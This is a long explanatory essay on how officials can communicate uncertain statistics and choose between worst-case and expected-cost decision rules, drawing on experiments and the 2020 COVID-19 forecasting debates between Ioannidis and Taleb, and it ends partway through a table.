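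Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of COVID-19. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points. A second study, in the UK, used daily deaths for the past week (555, with a range of 439 to 698) and a forecast for the next week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Adding the range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure.

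However, people who saw a range in this second study did not think the figures were any more uncertain than people who saw no range did. Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because many readers ignore them. A hospital planner will still use the range, but an official who wants the public to know that deaths could nearly double should say so in a sentence.

Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which giving a range for forecast COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists. But *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

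### Telling people that the evidence is weak

When data are sparse, officials often worry most about the quality of the evidence, which a range does not express. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a graphic stating that wearing eye protection cut the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. The original graphic, made for The Lancet, included a low rating for this evidence. In the second of two trials, 1,191 people saw the graphic with a "high quality" label, a "low quality" label or no label.

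| Rating from 1 to 7 | "High quality" | No label | "Low quality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.07 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.11 |

Schneider and colleagues concluded that people treat evidence without a quality label as high quality. They also suggested that people may instead assume average quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good. Either way, leaving out the label makes weak evidence look better than it is.

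*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, which describes trials in Norway and the United States, reports that disclosing uncertainty made people less likely to say they would wear glasses for protection. In the first trial, people who saw a "low" label were less willing to wear eye protection than people who saw a "high" one, but the second trial found no significant difference. If glasses do work, that reluctance could lead to infections, so a health agency may be tempted to leave the uncertainty out.

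But people who agree to something because they overestimate the evidence have not made an informed choice, and they may feel cheated when a better study appears. The official could give the rating along with the reason for acting anyway, for example that the evidence is weak but glasses are cheap and do no harm. Schneider and colleagues did not test giving a reason with the rating, so it might not fully restore people's willingness.

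### When later evidence contradicts the announcement

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, they asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and promised it would bring infections down and end restrictions. In the other, the representative gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said the vaccine would "hopefully" bring infections down. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the effectiveness nearer 40%.

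The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person who had heard the cautious version would be more trusting than one who had heard the confident version about 60% of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, though the remaining difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

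The cautious version did better even though its range also excluded the right answer, 40%. The explanation or the word "hopefully" may have mattered more than the range, but Batteux and colleagues changed all of these at once and could not separate the effects.

They also cite an experiment on intelligence forecasts, in which people who learned that a terrorist attack had happened thought better of forecasters who had expressed uncertainty. A similar experiment on geological forecasts showed no clear difference. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing, including information about uncertainties.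 This is weaker evidence, because people who already distrust vaccines may blame the communication for a view they would have held anyway.

Communicators can also express too much uncertainty. In an earlier experiment about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic, communicators said they were "not sure exactly how effective it will be", which lowered trust and willingness to be vaccinated. Batteux and colleagues suspect that the statement did harm because it was so vague and uncertain.

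### Agreement on a range and open disagreement

Suppose two experts both say that a medicine helps between 30% and 70% of patients. Now suppose instead that one says 30% and the other says 70%. The possible outcomes are much the same, but Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people dislike the second situation more and consider conflicting sources less credible. One likely reason is that two experts who give different exact figures can't both be right, while two who give the same range can.

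In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) had 100 people read claims by two bloggers about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. The bloggers' credibility averaged 41 out of 100 when both said 30–70%, but only 24 when one said 30% and the other 70%. Participants would have exchanged the uncertain chance of success for a known chance of 38% when the bloggers disagreed and 45% when both gave the range.

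Credentials help disagreeing sources seem credible. In a second experiment, which covered only the medicine, disagreeing doctors scored 51 for credibility, slightly more than the 49 for agreeing bloggers with no stated profession but less than the 62 for agreeing doctors. Disagreement also didn't lower credibility for everyone, as 36% of participants thought disagreeing sources were at least as credible as agreeing ones.

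Zhu and colleagues' four examples all involve good outcomes, such as a cure or a prize. Smithson found that when the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between preferring conflict and imprecision. Risk estimates concern bad outcomes, so disagreement over a fatality rate may do less damage than disagreement over headphones. But *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* reports that people tend to make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict, perhaps because relying on the more cautious figure seems prudent.

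Telling people which models the experts used may not help much. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* describes an experiment on climate projections in which people reacted to whether the forecasts agreed and how precise they were, but ignored the labels describing the experts and their models.

Reviews of the wider research are less consistent. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Disagreement accounted for most of the harmful effects and never had a beneficial one. The review reports no harmful effects from ranges and probabilities, although its own table includes a study in which these made experts seem less competent. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that disagreement and numerical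 uncertainty both made attitudes slightly more negative, and that neither affected credibility. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence of the effect of disagreement itself, because they kept the possible values the same and changed only whether the sources agreed.

It would be misleading for the official to announce that experts put the fatality rate between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10 if neither team accepts the other's figure. The hospital team might also appear on television that evening, and viewers would learn that the experts disagree and that the official had hidden it. It would be better to bring the teams together before the press conference. They may find that their figures differ only because they counted different groups. If a real disagreement remains, the official should describe it and explain its cause before someone else does.

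### What the experiments leave out

Most of the ranges in these experiments were much narrower than the official's.

| Estimate | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment rate on the BBC site | 3.7–4.1% | 1.1 |
| Net migration from the EU to the UK | 68,000–132,000 | 1.9 |
| Forecast of daily COVID-19 deaths | 371–1,081 | 2.9 |
| COVID-19 patients aged 70–80 needing hospital care | 10–34% | 3.4 |
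| Fall in UK unemployment | 17,000–215,000 | 13 |
| The official's fatality rate | 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 | 50 |

The result for the fall in unemployment is encouraging, but readers may care less about that figure than a parent with a sick child would care about a fatality rate. None of the experiments described here concerned AI. Experts on AI often disagree openly, so the findings on conflict may be more relevant to it than the findings on ranges.

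Most participants also read a single text and answered questions immediately. Batteux and colleagues contradicted their announcement once, after an imaginary week, but an official who revises an estimate weekly could contradict earlier figures a dozen times in three months. Gustafson and Rice mention a longitudinal study in which hearing about both the benefits and harms of nanotechnology had no effect on trust, but few people have strong feelings about it. The newest work adds little evidence about effects over time, since Dries and colleagues and Guo and colleagues pooled earlier studies, and Zhu and colleagues tested a wide range in a single sitting.

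Opponents can also use an admission of doubt as an argument for doing nothing, as campaigns about tobacco and climate change have done. Gustafson and Rice list two climate experiments in which portrayals of disagreement made scientists seem less certain, but warning people about such tactics could remove the effect. The official could give a similar warning, such as "Some people will say there is nothing to worry about because we don't know the fatality rate. But even our lowest estimate would mean 20 deaths among 10,000 infected people."

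### What to say, what to link to and what to drop

The official should always disclose doubt that could change what a listener does. When reporting a number, the official should usually give the best estimate followed by a range. If the evidence is weak or experts disagree, the official should say so in the same statement and give the date of the next update.

A report can put the method for calculating the range, the criteria for the quality rating and each model's results behind a link, along with ranges for figures that don't affect anyone's decision. Essential information should stay on the main page, because the table of definitions that Budescu's volunteers could open with a button did little to help them.

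The caveat "There is some uncertainty around this figure" is best dropped because it consistently lowers trust in the number, sometimes lowers trust in the source, and gives no information about the size or cause of the doubt. Kerr and colleagues advise against using it in place of a range. "Estimated" is harmless, but readers barely notice it, so it doesn't count as disclosure. If nobody can give a credible range, a bare admission of uncertainty may be the only honest option, but it can still be specific about what is missing. In an earthquake study that Gustafson and Rice describe, people trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limits.

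For the press conference, the official could write:

"Among patients ill enough to need hospital care, we expect about 1 in 10 to die. A household survey suggests the figure is much lower, about 1 in 500, among everyone who catches the virus. The survey is weak evidence because some people who reported a fever probably had a different illness. We are now testing people at random and will publish the first results on Friday."

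## Deciding when to reason from the worst case

The first random test results arrive on Friday, but the official has to decide tonight whether schools open tomorrow. Advisers put the chance of a severe epidemic anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, and they won't agree by morning. Rules for choosing in this position can give different answers.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose the official puts all losses on one scale, including money, missed lessons and deaths. Closing schools causes a loss of 10 whatever happens and prevents a severe epidemic. Keeping them open causes no loss if the outbreak is mild and a loss of 1,000 if it is severe.

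| | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close schools | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep schools open | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 |

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. To find an option's expected cost, you multiply each possible cost by its probability and add the results. At a 1% chance of a severe epidemic, keeping schools open has an expected cost of 10, the same as closing them. Above 1%, closing is better. Across the advisers' range of 0.2% to 5%, the expected cost of keeping schools open runs from 2 to 50, so the rule doesn't settle the choice. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help much, because the result depends on which average you use. The ordinary average is 2.6%, which favours closing, but the geometric mean, which is five times the bottom of the range and a fifth of the top, is exactly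 1%, where the two options are tied.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss from closing the schools is 10 and the worst loss from keeping them open is 1,000, so the official closes them.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best choice in hindsight. If the official closes schools and the outbreak is mild, the regret is 10, because keeping them open would have caused no loss. If the official keeps them open and the outbreak is severe, the regret is 990, because closing them would have caused a loss of only 10. Closing has the smaller maximum regret, so the official again closes the schools.

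Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses probabilities, so the official can apply them without settling the advisers' dispute. But under either rule, the official would close schools even if the chance of a severe epidemic were one in a billion. Closing is worthwhile at any cost below 1,000 under maximin and at any cost below 500 under minimax regret. Minimizing expected cost would justify closing only at a cost below 50, even at the advisers' highest probability.

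The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example of excessive caution. One option pays either 7 or 6, and another pays either 15 or 5. Under maximin, you would choose the first because its worst outcome is one point better, giving up a possible 15. That would be absurd if you knew the 15 had a 99% chance.

### When acting could also end in disaster

So far, we have assumed that closing schools has a small, certain cost. Now suppose there is a third possibility, in which the outbreak is mild but the closure sets off a chain of job losses and untreated illness that costs 2,000.

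| | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak, closure backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close schools | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Keep schools open | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Both worst-case rules now favour keeping schools open. The worst loss is 2,000 for closing and 1,000 for staying open, and the largest regret is 2,000 for closing and 990 for staying open. If the loss from the backfire were 900 instead, both rules would favour closing again. The choice depends on which disaster is larger, not on how likely either one is.

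When the official compares expected costs, the new scenario affects the decision in proportion to its probability. If the chance of a backfire is 0.1%, the official should close schools when the chance of a severe epidemic is above 1.2%. If the chance of a backfire is 1%, that threshold rises to 3%. The official has to estimate a second probability, but a far-fetched disaster can no longer reverse the decision by itself.

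Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different choices, as in an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it. The lake might also recover without help, or die regardless. Its death would be a loss of 12 units of value, and adding the chemical would be a loss of 5 because it harms animals that drink the water.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
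|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under maximin, people would do nothing, because a poisoned and dead lake is the worst outcome. Under minimax regret, they would add the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people would miss by holding back.

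### What a week's delay costs and teaches

The official could also wait for better data. With a three-day doubling time, a week's delay makes the outbreak about five times as large. If the cost of closing schools rises in proportion, because a larger outbreak takes longer to control, closing a week later would cost 50 instead of 10.

Even so, waiting can be better. If a week of testing would show for certain whether the disease is severe, the loss from waiting is 50 if it is and zero if it isn't. With a 5% chance of a severe epidemic, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5, compared with 10 for closing schools now. But this assumes that the tests are accurate and that closing schools still works a week later. If the tests would miss a severe disease one time in five, and the schools therefore stayed open, the expected loss from waiting would rise to 12 and closing now would be better. If closing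 would no longer work at all after a week, the expected loss from waiting would be 50.

Some signs of severity come too late to be useful. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch (2020), in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, pointed out that demand for intensive care lags new infections by about three weeks. If infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time. Even if all new infections stopped on the day the first patients reached intensive care, daily admissions could still rise about 128-fold.

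How much a week's data helps depends on how people collect it. Data with five times as many deaths would reduce random error, but only random testing would quickly correct the bias from missed mild cases. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 known infections, and nobody knows whether the true number is three times or 300 times as large. Testing 1,000 people at random would find about 3 infections in the first case and about 300 in the second.

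The official can also close schools and run the random tests in the same week. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses Hansson's term "delay fallacy" for the idea that we shouldn't decide now because we will know more later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new information is likely to change the decision and is valuable enough to justify the delay.

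They also point out that uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected harm. Suppose infections are equally likely to double three times or five times over the next two weeks. They will then grow 8-fold or 32-fold, an average of 20-fold. An official who assumed four doublings would expect only 16-fold growth. Someone who minimises expected harm therefore has a reason to be more cautious when the growth rate is uncertain, even without using maximin.

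### Conditions for worst-case reasoning

Few people defend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls, who had used it in his theory of justice, to specify when it makes sense. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Gardiner has four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
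3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Home insurance is an everyday example. The premium is a small loss, most people would find losing an uninsured house unacceptable, and fires do happen. The official's original decision also fits if parents and teachers consider the harm from closing schools minor. If closure could itself cause a disaster, the guaranteed minimum is no longer acceptable and maximin is no longer justified.

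The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposed separate principles for two kinds of harm. For irreversible harm, a regulator would check that:

1. people could not undo the harm, or could do so only at great cost;
2. regulators know too little about its size and probability, but may learn more;
3. a precaution now would keep open the option of preventing the harm later, at a reasonable price.

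For catastrophic harm, the regulator would check that:

1. the worst outcome would be catastrophic;
2. nobody can assign it a reliable probability;
3. the precaution is worth its cost and doesn't create comparable dangers.

The first principle treats precaution as a way to keep a choice open. A two-week school closure during random testing could qualify, since schools can reopen but nobody can reverse an infection. The closure becomes less valuable if it continues after the results arrive.

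Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, set much narrower conditions but demand a much stronger response. They would forbid an action if:

1. the harm could spread through the whole system instead of staying local;
2. the result could be ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, such as human extinction;
3. the possible harm is fat-tailed, which means that one extreme event can outweigh all the others combined;
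4. scientists are not nearly certain that the action is safe.

Wealth is fat-tailed, unlike body weight, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people but nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Under its conditions for worst-case reasoning, "The Precautionary Principle" rejects genetically modified crops but supports ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local. Worst-case reasoning also doesn't apply to vaccines under these conditions.

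Taleb and his co-authors base their argument on repetition. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, a society would almost certainly survive taking it once. Its chance of surviving 10,000 repetitions is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 50,000 is below 1%. Since each risk looks acceptable by itself, people could go on accepting such risks until one caused ruin. They conclude that any genuine risk of ruin should be treated as if ruin were inevitable.

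The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. If people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, the total chance of ruin stays below 1 in 5,000 forever. The argument is much stronger against a permanent policy of taking small risks of extinction than against a single risk that nobody plans to repeat.

Taleb and his co-authors also argue that ruin is an infinite harm, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has infinite expected harm, and the official can't say that a one-in-a-billion risk is better than a one-in-ten risk. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite harm would avoid this problem and still justify great caution.

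### Objections to precaution

Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it can forbid every option. Closing schools might harm children and keeping them open might harm their grandparents, so a ban on any possible harm rules out both. Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This answers the objection when only one option risks catastrophe, but not in the school example, where closing could also backfire.

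Taleb and colleagues reply that people who cross a road risk only themselves, and one person's accident does not spread to others. They are also wary of precautions that add something new to a complex system, because these may create the danger people want to avoid. They prefer to remove the source of a threat or put up barriers that keep failures local. By this reasoning, restricting travel early in an epidemic is a better precaution than introducing an untested treatment.

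Someone still has to decide which option carries the risk of ruin. Golden rice is a genetically modified crop designed to reduce vitamin A deficiency. Taleb and his co-authors give little weight to its benefits because there are other ways to supply the vitamin and because an unknown harm from the crop could spread worldwide. A person who sees malnutrition as the certain harm and ecological ruin as far-fetched would reach the opposite conclusion. The ruin argument can't settle their disagreement, because it applies only once they agree that ruin is a real possibility.

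Another objection is that there is no natural worst case, because people can always imagine something worse. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, asked whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance, a 0.001% chance or one far smaller, and what harm they should accept to do so. Gardiner tries to deal with this by requiring that outcomes be realistic. Applying that requirement seems to take a probability, and his first condition is that nobody has one, but a rough lower bound may be enough. The advisers can't choose between 0.2% and 5%, but they can agree that a severe epidemic is far more likely than an asteroid impact this week.

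A cut-off can also exclude threats that matter. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. Newer threats are the hardest to assess, so an official may leave one out because the evidence is thin rather than because the risk is small.

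Choosing the scenarios also introduces bias. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not prepared for a virus that spread widely from people without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of emergency capabilities.

The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by scientific arguments, such as whether it has precedents and fits what researchers already know. A new respiratory virus clearly meets both criteria. People will still disagree, but an agency can publish its reasons for including each scenario, and outsiders can propose scenarios it has missed.

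*There is no core to precaution* questions whether Gardiner's rule, or any single formula, can capture what people mean by caution, and points instead to the varied practices people use in navigation. That seems to describe careful people accurately. A ship's captain may slow down, post a lookout and keep away from rocks without choosing between maximin and minimax regret. But a government that closes schools has to justify the decision to people who object, and a list of conditions gives them something specific to challenge.

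### Looking for a plan that works in many scenarios

Lempert and his RAND colleagues developed a different approach, robust decision making. Analysts calculate how each of several plans performs across a wide range of scenarios, without having to agree on probabilities or concentrate on one worst case. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plans and test them again. They aim for a plan with acceptable results in as many scenarios as possible, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

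Suppose the official will accept a cost of up to 100. A third plan is to spend 3 on a week of reliable random testing and close schools only if the disease proves severe.

| Plan | Mild | Severe, doubling every 3 days | Severe, doubling every 2 days | Mild, closure backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Close now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Test for a week, then decide | 3 | 53 | 116 | 3 |

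Every plan fails in at least one scenario, but testing fails by only 16, compared with 900 for keeping schools open and 1,900 for closing now. Testing fails when infections double faster than about every 2.1 days, because the outbreak grows too much during the week that testing takes. If the laboratories can finish in five days, the cost in this fast-growth scenario falls to 60 and the plan passes in all four scenarios. The official has learned that the speed of the laboratories matters more than further debate over whether the chance is 0.2% or 5%.

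The method still needs judgment. Someone chose the limit of 100, and the testing plan would look worse if the tests could miss a severe disease. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds also gives them equal weight. If the official added ten slightly different versions of a backfiring closure, closing now would appear to fail in almost every scenario. Analysts can reduce this problem by choosing in advance which features to vary, as Mengesha and his co-authors did, and covering every combination.

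They tried the approach on government preparations for crises involving AI, such as loss of control of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. They rated how useful different government capabilities would be in each scenario, then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. The ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules. But under a rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%.

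This was a small pilot in which the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, so the ranking is weak evidence about AI. If Mengesha and colleagues' finding holds more widely, governments could check which measures several rules support, begin with those, and debate the rules only where the choice of rule would change the decision.

### January 2020: acting before the numbers were known

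COVID-19 was an early test of these ideas, because people on both sides wrote down their advice before they knew how the pandemic would turn out. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, dated 26 January 2020, when little was known about the virus, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) called for restrictions on movement. They argued that air travel had made the world so connected that past epidemics were a poor guide to how fast a new one would spread. They expected isolation and contact tracing to be overwhelmed once many people were infected.

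They were right about the speed and about the value of acting early. They also pointed out that temperature checks at ports might fail if people without symptoms could pass on the virus. About half of the infected people on the Diamond Princess had no symptoms when tested.

Norman and colleagues were wrong to claim that practically all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse. They mentioned that the delay between infection and death makes early estimates of the death rate too low, but not that missing mild infections makes them too high.

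The note also relied on the ruin argument, which did not clearly apply to COVID-19. It accepted that humanity would very probably survive any one such event, but claimed that repeated exposure to pandemics would eventually cause extinction. That claim supports permanent defences such as border monitoring better than it supports any particular restriction in 2020. Early action is simpler to justify under Gardiner's conditions, since nobody knew the probabilities, a few weeks of reduced travel had a limited cost, and earlier pandemics had killed tens of millions of people.

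### March 2020: Ioannidis and Lipsitch

By mid-March, governments were considering much more expensive measures. In his article of 17 March, Ioannidis warned of "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". His range for the fatality rate included values below that of seasonal flu. If the true rate was that low, he wrote, locking down the world could be like an elephant jumping off a cliff to escape a house cat. He worried about financial crisis, unrest and untreated heart attacks and strokes. In effect, he was arguing that precaution also had a worst case, the backfire scenario.

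He noted that nobody knew how well lockdowns worked, and that school closures might backfire if children spent more time with elderly relatives. He was also right that governments should repeatedly test random samples of the population.

He judged the danger much less accurately. The United States had recorded 68 deaths by 16 March, and he asked whether growth to 680,000 was a realistic scenario or "bad science fiction". The country eventually recorded more than a million deaths, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. On 9 April, he estimated fewer than 40,000 US deaths for the season, but by the end of June there had been about 123,000.

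Lipsitch replied the next day. He agreed about the missing data but argued that two of the unknowns partly cancelled out. Nobody knew how many people were infected or what share of them would become critically ill, but hospitals could already count the critical cases, which are the product of the two. At the peak in Wuhan, so many people were critically ill that the same proportion of the US population would have filled every intensive-care bed in the country.

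Wuhan's full hospitals are a good answer to the argument from a low fatality rate. If the city had ten times as many infections as anyone had counted, each infection was less dangerous, but just as many patients needed hospital care. The uncounted infections would be reassuring only if so many people were already immune that the epidemic was about to end. Lipsitch thought that would require nearly half the population to be immune, and countries with good testing were far below that level.

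He had already applied similar reasoning to places without data. At a press conference on 11 March, reported by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he said that every place in the United States either had many known cases or had not looked for them. He advised assuming that places that had not looked also had many cases. With growth this fast and so little testing, that was better than assuming that places without confirmed cases were safe.

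He was less clear about how long the measures should last. He saw only two options at that moment, long-term social distancing or overwhelmed hospitals, and admitted that months or years of distancing could "hardly be imagined". His case for acting immediately was strong, but it didn't show that every measure was worth keeping for a year.

### The later exchange

The two sides continued their debate in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, where Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued that forecasts had failed and misled governments. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but the actual number was 896.

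These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because people changed their behaviour. As Taleb and colleagues replied, nobody can judge a warning by its accuracy if people act on it. New York shut down before the peak, so its hospital count doesn't show what would have happened without action. But this defence is weaker for models that already assume restrictions, because their forecasts should be closer to the result.

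Later studies support much of the criticism of forecasting. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. If forecasts are this poor, a government has more reason to use plans that don't depend on them, but no more reason to wait.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts were close to useless, and added that forecasting a range of outcomes was very hard. He complained that an article about failed predictions should have mentioned Ioannidis's own estimate of 40,000 deaths. The journal version of the article later acknowledged that Ioannidis's forecasts had failed.

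Part of the dispute concerned the history of epidemics. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 major outbreaks and found that deaths were extremely fat-tailed. They estimated that the tail exponent, α, which describes how quickly larger disasters become rarer, was below 1. If α is 1, an outbreak with ten times as many deaths is ten times as rare. If α is 0.5, it is only about three times as rare, so the largest outbreaks account for most of the deaths and the average does not stabilise as data accumulate.

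Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that these were the most famous outbreaks, and that thousands of smaller ones had gone unrecorded. Taleb and his co-authors replied that studying extremes requires extreme cases, and that α stayed below 1 when they repeatedly picked 30 of the 72 outbreaks at random. This resampling shows that no single outbreak drives the result, but it can't correct for outbreaks missing from the 72. Even if their α is right, it only describes how bad an outbreak may become once it is large. An official facing a new virus also needs to know how often new viruses cause large outbreaks, which requires counting the small ones too.

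Taleb's side compared precaution to wearing a seat belt and buying fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues answered that a long lockdown could be like paying more for insurance than the house is worth. They argued that anyone who considers extreme numbers of COVID-19 deaths should also consider extreme harms from lockdowns, such as more deaths from tuberculosis. The same logic applies in the example where closing schools could backfire.

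By then, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and his co-authors accepted "better-safe-than-sorry" responses until evidence was available, and said an immediate lockdown made sense when 50 million deaths seemed possible. Taleb's side attributed lockdowns to the failure to quarantine travellers early, and warned that they could do lasting damage. Both recommended masks and limits on large gatherings.

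Gardiner's conditions help separate the decisions that the two sides often argued about together:

| Condition | Travel limits in January 2020 | Months of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | Yes | Partly, and less so as data arrived |
| Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum | Yes, if the limits were brief | No, because of lost work, schooling and medical care |
| Unacceptable outcome if rejected | Yes | Yes, if hospitals would otherwise be overwhelmed |
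| Realistic threat | Yes | Yes |

The case for maximin was therefore good in January but much weaker for a long lockdown, which required comparing the harms on both sides. For a short lockdown in March, the strength of the case was somewhere in between. Lipsitch's evidence from hospitals could justify that lockdown by expected harm, without using maximin.

The two sides still disagreed about whether caution should fade as data arrive. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* says people may focus on bad outcomes because nobody can give them precise probabilities or because their severity earns them extra weight. Better data weaken the first reason but not the second. Ioannidis and his co-authors wanted governments to drop extreme forecasts once they had solid evidence about the virus. Taleb's side replied that the tail risk remained, partly because viruses mutate.

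Data justified some relaxation. By summer 2020, researchers knew that the risk of death was about 1,000 times higher for people over 80 than for children, so governments could concentrate protection on places such as nursing homes. But data from one wave did not reliably predict the next. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, forecasters' 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing.

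## Publishing a worst case so that it is not taken for a forecast

An agency preparing for the worst has to give hospitals a number to plan for, and that number usually reaches the public too, often without the assumptions behind it. A year later, someone compares it with what happened and calls it a failed prediction. Something like this happened to figures for swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, although the experts who produced each figure had stated its conditions in writing.

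### How the UK builds a reasonable worst case

A reasonable worst case is a severe but plausible scenario that planners choose to prepare for. It is neither the most likely outcome nor the worst imaginable. For pandemic influenza, UK planners started from the pandemics of the twentieth century, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They assumed that up to half the population would fall ill, in one or more waves of 15 weeks, and that up to 2.5% of those who fell ill would die. In a population of 60 million, that is up to 750,000 deaths.

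These figures leave out the effect of handwashing, antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care, according to related guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). This is sensible when deciding how many drugs to buy, since a death toll that already assumed treatment would make the treatment look unnecessary. But it means the 750,000 is a projection that assumes these measures have no effect, and people who want to know what will probably happen need a different number.

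The planners themselves warned that combining the figures could mislead, because a very high illness rate and a very high death rate were relatively unlikely to occur together. A scenario can be much less likely than any of the assumptions behind it. Suppose the planners' best estimates are that 10% of people will fall ill and 0.1% of those will die. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance of an illness rate of 30% or more, and the same chance of a fatality rate of 0.35% or more. If the two rates are independent, the chance of both being that high is 1 in 100. The chance of at least as many deaths is greater, about 1 in 30, because an even higher fatality rate could make up for fewer illnesses. (This assumes that each rate is as likely to be double the best estimate as half of it.) With a third factor of the same kind, that chance would fall to about 1 in 75.

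A published worst case can give false reassurance as well as false alarm if it implies that services are prepared for it. Under guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), local services were expected to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks, with national help beyond that. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an official review of the UK's response to swine flu, Hine (2010) found that few areas were confident of managing even this middle range when the pandemic began. She thought it would be unsatisfactory for a national plan to imply that services could handle many more deaths than they were equipped for.

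### Three worst cases and their headlines

| | Swine flu, UK, 2009 | Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014 | COVID-19, Great Britain, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
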